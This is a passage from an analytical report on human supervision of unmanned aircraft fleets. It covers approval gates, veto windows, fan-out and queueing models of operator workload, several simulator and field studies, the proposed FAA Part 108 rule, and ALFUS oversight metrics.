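*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, analyzes the same experiment further and reports the largest benefit from human involvement. Each participant supervised two search aircraft, an armed aircraft and an unmanned boat. Software on the vehicles assigned tasks and planned paths. The participant identified targets, approved weapon launches, added search areas and decided which tasks to include in the overall plan.

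To estimate what the planner could do without guidance, the researchers had one operator complete 27 sessions, accepting every plan and adding nothing. They compared these sessions with those of nine participants who had considered new plans when prompted. These nine changed about 30 per cent of the proposed plans.

| Task | Result with human guidance |
| --- | --- |
| Covering the search area | Up to 30 per cent more area at the 30- and 45-second intervals, no significant gain at 120 |
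| Finding targets | Up to 50 per cent more, and over 20 per cent more at every interval |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable gain |
| Destroying hostile targets | No significant difference |

The planner's design explains much of the gain in searching. To keep the calculations manageable, each vehicle planned its search path only four waypoints ahead. It could search its surroundings efficiently but omit a promising area on the far side of the map. A person could see that area, create a search task there and leave the software to work out the path. People were also better at judging when to search a place again.

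Guidance made no difference to tracking, which required rapid calculations about several moving targets and vehicles. The planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time, so there was little to improve, and people could influence tracking only indirectly. Guidance also made no difference to moving the armed aircraft into position, which followed simple rules. A person still had to identify each target as hostile and approve the attack.

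The 50 per cent figure applies only to a selected group of nine of the 31 participants. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The nine were also significantly better performers. If the other 22 had matched the unaided planner, a 50 per cent gain among the nine would have averaged less than 15 per cent across all 31. An organisation that trained and selected its operators might come closer to 50 per cent, but the experiment does not show how many people could learn to work this way.

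The comparison also depends on the planner. If a newer planner looked further ahead, people would have less to add to the search. Human guidance will probably remain useful when the person has outside information, such as a report of where a missing boat was last seen.

The participants improved the search mostly by adding goals and changing plans, rather than by catching dangerous proposals, which is the purpose of an approval gate. A person could therefore score high for guidance and still have a low detection rate.

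### Reasons, plays and alternatives

Showing operators the machine's reasons for a proposal is one way to make wrong proposals easier to catch. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this with participants who gave orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a second choice. Participants saw only the basic plan in one block of missions, the plan with the agent's reasoning in another, and the plan with the agent's reasoning and uncertainty in a third.

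In three of the eight missions in each block, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as a commander's intentions. Participants made better decisions as the display showed more information. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

A list of the facts behind a proposal can show an operator what information the machine lacks. If the flood aircraft's request includes "no other aircraft near the roof", an operator who has heard about a rescue helicopter can see the mistake. An explanation is much less useful when the machine's own data are wrong. Watchkeeper's software could have displayed that its altimeters read less than one metre, but the crew would have needed another source of height to know that the reading was false.

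Displays may need to show uncertainty as prominently as the proposal. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators under pressure ignored the difference between likely and unlikely clashes because the display did not show it. Showing the percentage likelihood of each clash might have helped, as might fading the distant ones.

Delegation is another way to reduce the number of requests. As in team sports, people can agree on a "play" beforehand and later call it by name. For the flood aircraft, "inspect roof" might mean flying to the roof at 120 metres, circling once, taking four pictures and returning to the route. The operator makes one decision instead of approving each turn, and can adjust the height or cancel the play.

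Squire and colleagues tested something similar in 2006 with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people directed teams of robots. According to Chen and colleagues, mission time fell when participants could choose between a fixed sequence of automated actions and steering from waypoint to waypoint, even though switching between tasks or strategies slowed their responses by several seconds. Being able to choose matters as much as having the automated sequence, because a fixed sequence will not suit every roof.

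A play bundles several actions under one name, so an operator may not expect all of them. Olson and Sarter found that pilots were worst at noticing when automation did more than they expected. An operator who remembers "inspect roof" as a single circle, for example, may not realise that the current version also descends for close-up pictures. Short plays, a preview of the path and a warning when someone has changed a play would reduce this risk.

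Software can also offer two or three proposals, so that the operator can compare their drawbacks, such as a later arrival or a missed bridge, instead of only judging whether a single proposal is acceptable. After the trouble with the active version, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee redesigned the display so that operators could test a delay before requesting it. When an operator selected a target, the display showed which clashes and late arrivals would remain, and which new ones would appear, if the command granted the delay. The researchers concluded from their two experiments that recommendations about local problems worked better than ones about the whole schedule.

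The planner in the 50 per cent study had a similar tool, which showed the current plan, the software's proposal and the operator's own version side by side, with more colour for the plan that covered more area and more tasks. Roth and Schulte built a planning agent for pilots who receive requests from other people to use their unmanned aircraft. The agent works out several ways to fit a request into the mission and evaluates each. They tested it at different levels of automation with military pilots in a helicopter simulator.

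Alternatives do not provide an independent check if they all come from the same data. If the map shows a storm in the wrong place, three routes around it will all share that error. Comparing alternatives also takes time, so they are better suited to a detour with a minute to spare than to a landing that is about to fail.

Training can supplement all of these designs. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance feedback, combined with practice scenarios, made people less likely to misjudge the automation or to refuse to use an aid they knew was better. Feedback is harder to give in real operations, because people may never learn whether a rejected proposal was right.

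### From the simulator to service

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments across many fields. With a higher degree of automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness declined and people coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

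Management by consent is on the riskier side of that boundary, since the machine has already selected the action when it asks for approval. Where time allows, it may be better for the aircraft to show what it has found and let the operator choose the action. This would give the operator more work in every ordinary case, including the many where the machine would have chosen correctly. The meta-analysis gives a general pattern and does not show where a particular drone should stop analysing and start proposing.

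The small samples in the drone experiments limit what designers can conclude from them. If all three people in a group catch a wrong proposal, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, because at that rate all three would catch it about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). An experimenter needs about 56 wrong proposals to distinguish a detection rate of 70 per cent from one of 58 per cent, the point at which the low-pass gate starts to beat a ban. At an error rate of 2 per cent, that takes about 2,800 requests.

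Experimenters therefore make the machine wrong much more often than one in service should be. The agent in the transparency experiment was wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions, so participants soon had reason to check it. If an operator in service answered ten requests a day and one in 1,000 was wrong, the operator would meet an error once every 100 working days on average. Because people rely more on accurate aids, operators in service could well detect a smaller share of errors than participants in the laboratory.

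Professional crews may do better than students. They train for longer, know the aircraft and bear the consequences of a mistake, whereas participants in Cummings and Mitchell's study earned $10 an hour and could win a $50 prize. But the 757 pilots knew their aircraft and still missed many conflicts. Similar misunderstandings have killed people in service. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. Olson explains that the autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

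## One person supervising several aircraft

One of the main reasons to automate unmanned aircraft is to reduce the number of people each one needs. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) note that Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two, and that the US military wanted one person to control several aircraft instead. But every extra aircraft sends its requests to the same operator, who then has less time for each request and may reach some too late.

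### Neglect time and fan-out

Researchers use two durations to estimate how many aircraft one person can handle. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, defines neglect time (NT) as how long an unattended vehicle is expected to keep performing acceptably. Interaction time (IT) is the average time an operator must spend on a vehicle to restore or maintain good performance.

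Suppose an operator has just finished with one aircraft. It will manage alone for NT seconds, during which the operator can attend to NT/IT others. Adding the first aircraft gives the fan-out, the number of aircraft that one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If an aircraft can go 300 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, the fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11. Attending to all 11 aircraft takes 330 seconds, the full length of each aircraft's cycle, so the operator has no time left for a telephone call or a second look at a picture.

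Operators also lose time between aircraft, because they have to work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing. If this waiting time (WT) is added to each interaction, the formula becomes

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a wait of 45 seconds, the fan-out falls from 11 to 300/75 + 1 = 5, even though the aircraft are as capable as before. The operator now spends more time getting to each problem than solving it.

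The second formula works best for delays that use up the operator's time. If an aircraft waits because the operator is helping another one, that time is already included as interaction with the other aircraft. Counting it again would underestimate the fan-out. Time spent in a queue also depends on the number of aircraft, which is what the formula is used to calculate.

Both formulas use averages, and Crandall and colleagues consider neglect time and interaction time too crude to predict much of what a vehicle does. The flood aircraft might need no attention for an hour in clear weather but need it every five minutes among moving rain clouds. Their model uses a moment-by-moment log of which vehicle the operator is helping and what state every vehicle is in. From this log, they estimate how vehicles behave with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next one, and which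 one the operator tends to choose. A simulation combines these four estimates to predict how a change to the vehicles or the display would affect the team.

Approval gates reduce fan-out because an aircraft has to contact the operator even when it is performing well. If a gate makes the aircraft in the example require 30 seconds of attention every 150 seconds, fan-out, excluding waiting time, drops from 11 to 6.

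### Approvals as a queue

Several aircraft may send requests at the same time. Suppose an operator supervises twelve aircraft, each aircraft sends six requests an hour, and the operator takes 40 seconds on average to answer one. The 72 requests take 2,880 seconds of each hour, so the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time. When several requests arrive together, some of them must still wait, because the operator cannot use the idle time before they arrived to answer them.

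The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that answer times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), that the operator answers requests in order, and that no request expires. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy and s is the average answer time, then

average wait = s·ρ/(1 − ρ)

share of requests that wait longer than t = ρ·e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s)

With twelve aircraft, a request waits an average of 40 × 0.8/0.2 = 160 seconds before the operator starts on it, and about 59 per cent of requests wait longer than a minute.

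| Aircraft | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 60 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 40% | 27 seconds | 16% |
| 9 | 60% | 60 seconds | 33% |
| 12 | 80% | 160 seconds | 59% |
| 14 | 93% | 560 seconds | 84% |

Going from six aircraft to twelve doubles the operator's work but makes the average wait six times as long. With fifteen aircraft, the operator would be constantly busy and the queue would keep growing. On the flood flight, the detour to the roof began to put the fourth bridge or the landing reserve at risk after 64 seconds. An operator supervising twelve such aircraft would usually not have opened the request by then.

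Some of the model's assumptions are pessimistic. If every answer took exactly 40 seconds, the average wait would be 80 seconds instead of 160. If an aircraft sent no further requests until it had its answer, the average wait would fall to about 55 seconds, because waiting aircraft would stop adding to the queue. The waiting aircraft might still be circling and burning fuel.

The model is too optimistic in treating requests as independent. A storm could make all twelve aircraft ask for a new route at once, and the last would wait more than seven minutes. The operator may also have to fly one aircraft by hand. If that takes five minutes, the others make six requests on average in the meantime, which add up to four minutes of work. An operator who is already busy 80 per cent of the time needs about 20 minutes to clear that backlog.

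If the operator took 30 seconds over each request instead of 40, the average wait would fall from 160 seconds to 45, which gives a busy operator a strong reason to check less. A safer way to shorten the wait is to save those ten seconds with a display that puts the evidence in one place, or to stop requiring approval for minor decisions.

### What a veto window does to the queue

Suppose the same twelve aircraft switch to a 60-second veto window, and the countdown stops when the operator opens a request. The queue can no longer grow long, because any request that has waited 60 seconds leaves it. The operator is busy only 62 per cent of the time, and the requests they open have waited 15 seconds on average.

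But about 23 per cent of the requests, or 16 an hour, expire before the operator opens them, and the aircraft then carry out those actions without human review. A manager who saw only the response times would think the veto window had solved the problem.

The unopened requests also lower the detection rate. An operator who stops 70 per cent of the wrong proposals they open stops only about 54 per cent of all wrong proposals. The operator's judgement is as good as before, but this rate is below the roughly 58 per cent that the low-pass gate needed to do better than a ban.

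If the aircraft worked by consent and unanswered requests expired after 60 seconds, the same 23 per cent would count as refusals. Many good proposals would be rejected, but this would be safer wherever doing nothing is safe. A designer could also start each countdown only when the operator opens the request. The operator would then look at every request, but the long queue would return.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system would fire unless an operator vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training on a very complex system. A short queue of requests would not have been enough to prevent these deaths, because an operator who opens a request immediately still needs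 evidence that the target is friendly.

### Numbers from simulators

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier studies to see how the number of vehicles per person varied with automation. They assigned the levels of automation themselves, after the fact. In every study, the software handled basic flight control.

| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
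| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Groups of up to four aircraft | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Attacks on air defences | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

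One review of studies concludes that capacity levels off at four or five vehicles under management by consent and rises to between eight and twelve only under management by exception. Its own table does not quite support this. The study with the highest number, twelve missiles, required operator consent for mission decisions but fully automated navigation. Relieving operators of navigation may therefore increase capacity more than removing their final say on the mission. Missiles also fly fast and do not return, so operators have little time to interact with them.

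These maximum numbers come from studies that mostly relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable. When researchers instead counted fuel use, missed targets and delays against performance, their model predicted the best results with two to four combat aircraft and a significant decline beyond about five. The other study of combat aircraft tested four, six and eight, and the designers settled on four. Operators had got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and they destroyed more wrong targets as automation increased.

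In a recent experiment, output and awareness moved in opposite directions. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. They could let the drones work automatically, change a route or fly one drone by hand. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

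| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The fleet of 15 covered about 480 points in total, compared with about 380 for the fleet of 10. But the pilots' knowledge of which drones had stopped, and why, had already fallen by about a quarter between 5 and 10 drones. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can manage 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness, which overstates how well they kept track of 10.

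Pilots also supervised larger fleets differently. They intervened more often to improve the inspection when they had five drones, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alerts. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and 15 was something to do only in a simulator. The exact figures are uncertain because there were just six participants. The change in supervision still matters for approval gates, because an operator who only responds to alerts depends on the software to notice problems.

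### CODE

DARPA designed its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme around management by consent. According to DARPA's *CODE*, the aircraft would assess their situation and recommend actions for the whole team, and one mission supervisor would approve or reject those actions. A single decision could then cover several aircraft, leaving the supervisor with fewer requests to answer, but a wrong approval would be more serious because several aircraft would carry it out.

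DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of flight tests in Arizona that focused on how aircraft operated when they could not contact their supervisor. A human commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. When the testers cut communications and satellite navigation, the aircraft continued to search for and engage simulated targets without live human direction.

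In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real Tigershark aircraft flew with up to 14 virtual ones. The programme manager, Scott Wierzbanowski, said that existing procedures required at least one operator per aircraft and that with CODE one operator could command several (quoted in DARPA, 2019). A mission team in a small operations centre tracked the flights. DARPA's accounts do not report how many recommendations the supervisor received, how long the answers took or how many wrong recommendations the supervisor rejected.

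The flights are therefore good evidence that aircraft can cooperate without a link, but weak evidence that one person can supervise them well. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that the Navy planned to equip, so those aircraft would fly about ten times as far while waiting for the supervisor to answer a request.

### Workload in the OFFSET swarm

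DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme produced field measurements of an operator's workload. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the programme's last exercise, held in November 2021. A swarm of small drones and ground robots searched a mock town on a US Army base in Kentucky for markers that stood for civilians, enemies and explosives.

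The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset and seldom dealt with vehicles individually. The commander started preplanned phases of the mission or gave an order such as "survey this building", and the software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own paths. The fan-out formula describes such a swarm poorly because it is based on the operator attending to each aircraft separately.

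In a study by Adams and colleagues, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, on a scale of 0 to 100, from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Across twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3 per cent) were 60 or more, which the algorithm classed as overload. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their paper's title with an emphatic yes.

The commander's workload rose above the average in the busiest periods. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 74 different vehicles took part, and 16 per cent of the workload estimates showed overload. The highest estimate came seven minutes after the start, while the commander was working out which vehicles were still blocked above the launch area and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been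 knocked out of the game. The longest overload began after the visitors had left and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, long enough for three 60-second veto windows to open and close in succession.

The estimates may be too high in some respects and too low in others. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, so the algorithm probably overestimated physical effort on the day of the visit. The researchers could not use their eye tracker with the headset, so they used an average value from an existing model for visual workload. This is a serious gap because the commander supervises the swarm by looking at it. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and an ordinary operator would probably find it harder to use.

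Other people did much of the work around the swarm, such as watching for hazards in the field, changing batteries and preparing the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by an OFFSET team, lists five human roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. One person may control 100 robots through the command interface, but the whole operation needs many more people.

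The exercise shows that one trained person can direct a large swarm through group orders. The researchers measured the commander's workload but did not test whether the commander noticed wrong proposals.

### Several operators sharing many aircraft

An operating company can let a team of operators share the whole fleet instead of assigning each operator a fixed set of aircraft. NASA researchers call this *m*:*N* operation, in which *m* remote pilots handle *N* aircraft. In the queue model, requests wait an average of 160 seconds when two operators have twelve aircraft each, but 71 seconds when all 24 aircraft send their requests to whichever operator is free.

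Sharing can easily lose its advantage because an operator who receives a request from an unfamiliar aircraft has to find out where it is and what it was doing. If this adds five seconds to each answer, the average wait rises to 192 seconds, which is longer than with separate fleets. Sharing therefore works best when requests include the background an operator needs. Another option is for operators to handle only their own aircraft until the queue gets long, and then take requests from a colleague's as well.

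*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, shows how varied the work can be with an example of one pilot supervising four cargo aircraft. One has just taken off near Fort Worth, another is approaching the busy airspace around Dallas, a third is taxiing at Waco, and the fourth is joining the traffic at a small airfield without a control tower. The aircraft may use four types of data link, and the pilot may have to speak to three air traffic controllers while monitoring a shared radio frequency for the fourth aircraft. Two controllers could call at once, and the pilot can answer only one at a time. Sakakeeny and colleagues suggest digital messages as a partial remedy.

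In their framework, how people and machines divide a given function depends on how urgent a conflict is, how many aircraft each pilot supervises, and whether the link to the aircraft works. The framework is for designing these arrangements and does not test whether pilots can keep up with them.

Software could also help operators decide where to look. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested an assistant in a NASA wildfire simulation. Ten certified drone pilots each managed four small aircraft mapping the fire. In half the trials, the assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended an action once the score reached 50. Pilots could ask why, change the action or choose another.

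The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, although pilots seemed to prefer having it. Workload was low in all conditions, which left little room for improvement. The experiment was exploratory and had only ten participants, so it does not rule out that such assistants are useful, especially for larger fleets.

In one of its scenarios, a change in the weather reduced visibility for all four aircraft at once, and the assistant recommended landing them all with a single command. This avoids a queue, so a pilot with twelve aircraft could land them all in 40 seconds instead of spending eight minutes on separate requests. Such a command needs a check on each aircraft's landing site, because the pilot will not have time to look at every site.

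### Ratios for combat and delivery drones

Planners and companies have proposed pairing each crewed fighter with anywhere from three to eight Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US Air Force's unmanned jets. Trevithick (2026) writes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. The service wants at least 500 of the drones by 2032.

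On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned a conference about the burden on the people who will control unmanned aircraft. Cropsey said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general, that the Air Force risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything, and that pilots would need a relatively simple set of decisions.

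The queue example suggests why the number of drones per pilot matters. If each drone sends six requests an hour and each request takes 40 seconds to answer, three drones take up 20 per cent of the pilot's time and eight take up 53 per cent. The pilot has to handle these requests while flying a fighter. Combat would make this worse, because requests would arrive together in the few minutes when the pilot was busiest.

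Cropsey compared a good interface to a telephone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. That simplicity makes sense for giving orders, but an approval display is too simple if it leaves out the evidence that would make a pilot refuse. A large "approve" button beside a red triangle is easy to use, but the pilot also needs to know why the software classified the triangle as an enemy. Asking pilots fewer questions would be a safer way to simplify than showing them less about each one.

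One person can supervise many more delivery drones, because they fly short, similar routes and rarely need a decision. Suppose one person supervises 30 of them, and each sends a request every two hours. If each request takes 40 seconds, the supervisor is busy only 17 per cent of the time, and the average wait is eight seconds. If each drone sent six requests an hour, the same person would be overwhelmed. A ratio of aircraft to supervisors is therefore of little use for judging oversight without the number of requests per aircraft and the time each one takes.

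Routine flights also share hazards. If a storm made all 30 drones need help at once and the operator dealt with them one by one, the last would wait more than 19 minutes. The crane at Tolleson was another shared hazard, and the second MK30 took off minutes after the first had hit it. A fleet needs a command that holds every aircraft on the ground, and a rule for using it before anyone understands what has happened, because preventing a second crash is worth delaying a few parcels.

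### The proposed Part 108 rule

US rules for ordinary commercial drones are written for flights in which the remote pilot, or an observer helping the pilot, can see the aircraft. Companies that fly beyond visual range have needed waivers or other individual permissions. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules, Part 108, that would make such flights routine.

The proposal would move responsibility from an individual pilot towards the operating company, and divide the human role in two. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights, including whether its staff are trained and follow its procedures. A flight coordinator would oversee aircraft in the air and step in when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, so the company would have to make sure they were competent.

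The proposal calls for "simplified user interaction", in which the automation controls the flight and the flight coordinator intervenes with high-level commands, such as an instruction to return or land, rather than flying the aircraft by hand. This prevents one difficult aircraft from taking all of a coordinator's attention while requests from the others pile up. It also means the coordinator cannot take manual control as a last resort if the automation is wrong about the situation. If the automation wrongly detected a landing, for example, the coordinator would need a command to override that detection.

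Package delivery companies could fly up to 100 active aircraft with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, and would need a certificate to fly more. This limit applies to the company and does not mean that one coordinator can supervise 100 aircraft.

The proposal would also change right-of-way rules so that, under some conditions, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts, which would better protect people in older aircraft. A coordinator watching many drones is a poor substitute for onboard detection, since a conflict may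 last only seconds and the other aircraft may not appear on the screen.

The FAA has not yet issued the final rule, which Congress had required by 7 December 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on the morning of 8 December the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The FAA could still change the two roles and the limits on direct control.

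European Union rules stay closer to the idea of a pilot. For flights riskier than ordinary small-drone flying, including most flights beyond visual range, an operating company usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment and must name a remote pilot for each flight. The national authority can therefore consider the number of aircraft per pilot in each application. This allows a different ratio for delivering parcels over farmland than for inspections in a city, but it takes longer than applying one standard rule. Under either system, regulators could learn more about oversight from how long requests wait in the busiest hour than from how many aircraft each person supervises.

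## Measuring human interaction and oversight

Waiting times show whether an operator had a chance to look at a request before it expired, but not whether the operator would have recognised a bad proposal. The human-independence axis of the ALFUS framework measures how much a person does during a flight.

### The ALFUS metrics

Huang and colleagues list five metrics for human independence.

| Metric | Scale, from most to least independent |
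| --- | --- |
| Who starts communication | Seven ranks, from a machine that finds the right people and negotiates with them to one that relies on people to decide what it communicates |
| Interaction time ratio | Share of mission time a person spends interacting with the machine, from almost 0 to 100 per cent |
| Human planning ratio | Share of the plan that people wrote beforehand, from 0 to 100 per cent |
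| Level of command | A person assigns the mission, strategic goals, tactical goals, tasks, the route, autopilot settings or servo positions |
| Workload | Low, medium or high |

An approval gate is in the middle of the communication scale, at the rank "operator approval query". Machines that start appropriate conversations with the operator or other people rank higher, and machines that only prioritise information or list alternatives rank lower. Replacing a gate with a well-timed notification could therefore move an aircraft up the scale.

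Huang and colleagues define the planning ratio in two ways. Its name refers to human planning time divided by mission time, but its description refers to the share of the plan that people generated. If the plan for a one-day Global Hawk flight took three weeks to write, the time ratio would be far above 100 per cent, but the share of the plan that people generated can never exceed 100 per cent.

Workload is the least developed metric. The working group asked whether to measure it by the number of screens an operator has, the mouse clicks and keystrokes a task takes, or the share of time the operator can look away. These measures could easily give different results, since searching a river through a camera takes few clicks but allows no time to look away. Workload ratings also depend on the operator's training, experience and physical condition. The group was still considering whether to add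 Sheridan's levels of automation as a metric.

### Weights and averages

The axis score is a weighted average of the ratings on these metrics. The group's worked example divides the weighted sum by the number of metrics, which gives 7.8. With the same weights of 1 and 1.2, two perfect ratings of 10 would produce (10 × 1 + 10 × 1.2) / 2 = 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score within the scale and lowers the example's result to about 7.1.

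Suppose an evaluator gives the flood aircraft 5 for communication, 6 for interaction time, 1 for planning, 5 for level of command and 8 for workload. (These numbers are illustrative, because ALFUS does not explain how to convert the seven communication ranks into a score.) With equal weights, the average is 5. If the operator then starts approving every request after a glance, interaction time and workload both fall, so their ratings might rise to 8 and 9, which would raise the average to 5.6. The aircraft now appears more independent, although it hasn't changed and the operator is checking less.

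Huang and colleagues leave many questions about scoring open:

- Should the weights add up to one?
- How sensitive is a score to small changes in the input or the surroundings?
- Can evaluators compare scores across very different machines? They ask whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle have the same level of autonomy if neither needs a person.
- When should the lowest rating replace the average? A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly may be unable to carry out complex behaviour, however well it scores on everything else.

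The last question also matters for oversight, because an operator with an excellent display and plenty of time would have a good average score even if the abort button were disconnected.

### Forty minutes of interaction

ALFUS associates each range of autonomy with a band of interaction time.

| Autonomy | Interaction time | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 66 to 95 per cent | Decides and provides waypoints |
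| Middle | 36 to 65 per cent | Approves decisions and provides tactical goals |
| High | 6 to 35 per cent | Provides strategic goals and receives information from the machine |

Approving decisions can take much less than a third of a flight. If an aircraft sends ten requests in 100 minutes and the operator spends 40 seconds on each, interaction takes less than 7 per cent of the time. That share is in the high-autonomy band, even though a person approved all ten decisions.

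Two 100-minute flights might each include 40 minutes of interaction. On one, the operator steers a camera along a riverbank by hand. On the other, the operator spends a minute on each of 40 proposals, comparing the route with the map and the fuel figure with the wind. Both flights have an interaction time ratio of 40 per cent, which is in the middle band.

On the camera flight, the ratio mainly shows that the aircraft cannot point its own camera well enough. An operator absorbed in the picture may not notice that the aircraft is about to use its landing reserve. On the other flight, the operator at least spends the time on decisions that could be wrong. But if two of the 40 proposals were wrong, the ratio would be the same whether the operator stopped both or neither. Steering the camera can also help oversight, for example if the operator sees a power line that makes a later proposal dangerous.

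Huang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could divide interaction time into time spent operating controls, monitoring and acquiring sensor data. This would distinguish the two flights, but evaluators would have to agree on whether monitoring counts as interaction. For an operator who watches the screen attentively for 100 minutes without touching a control, the ratio is 100 per cent if monitoring counts and zero if only commands count.

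A low ratio of interaction time to flight time is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the operator interacts for five minutes in a 100-minute flight, a ratio of 5 per cent. This might reflect good delegation, if planners have set sensible delegated limits and the aircraft sends only three requests, so that the operator can spend 100 seconds on each. It might also reflect neglect, if the operator approves 30 requests in ten seconds each without reading them.

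The ratio is still useful for measuring how much a machine depends on people, which is what ALFUS was designed to measure. Like neglect time, it helps an operating company estimate how many operators it needs. To learn about oversight, the company has to find out what its operators do when a proposal is wrong.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to plant wrong proposals. A trainer can take a real request, change the predicted fuel so that it no longer fits the route, and see whether the operator rejects it. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real flight the software would have to block the planted action if the operator approved it, and the test would distract the operator from genuine requests.

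A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that an operator reliably catches errors. If an operator catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, by the same 3/*n* rule used for a new system's error rate. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the operator must catch all of 60 planted errors. The test also needs to include correct proposals, to measure how often the operator wrongly rejects them.

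The choice of planted errors can distort a test's result, and so can telling operators about the test. A detour that ends in the sea is easier to spot than one that quietly cancels a height limit, and operators will check more carefully if they know a test is under way. A company that wanted a good score could plant obvious mistakes and announce the date. It would learn more by having someone outside the crew choose errors from incident records and plant them occasionally over several months.

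### Answer times

An approval log shows how long the operator took to answer each request. An evaluator can compare this with the time needed to read the evidence, measured by timing trained people as they carefully check a sample of requests. If the fastest of them needs 20 seconds and an operator approves in three, the operator probably didn't check the request, unless they were already watching that aircraft and had seen the evidence before the request arrived.

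Answer times are better for finding requests that operators did not read than for showing that they judged the rest well. An operator who took a long time to answer may have been on the telephone, and one who knows that managers look for quick approvals can wait 20 seconds before pressing the button.

An operator may contribute little even to quick and correct answers. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions, and the software let participants select six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

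The group with one selectable action answered faster and more accurately than the others. Accuracy was measured over the first nine situations, in which the software always left a correct action available, so this group only had to click the one remaining option. Judged by speed and accuracy, these people would rank as the best overseers, even though the software had made the choice. Participants with two options were not significantly faster or more accurate than those with six.

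People with only one option also felt less responsible when the drone crashed, as it always did in the tenth situation. All participants could reject every action, but this could not save the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The participants in Faas and colleagues' study presumably had little drone experience, and a crash had no real consequences. The single-option condition still resembles an approval gate where the operator sees one proposal and rejecting it does not help.

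### Rejections and the approval log

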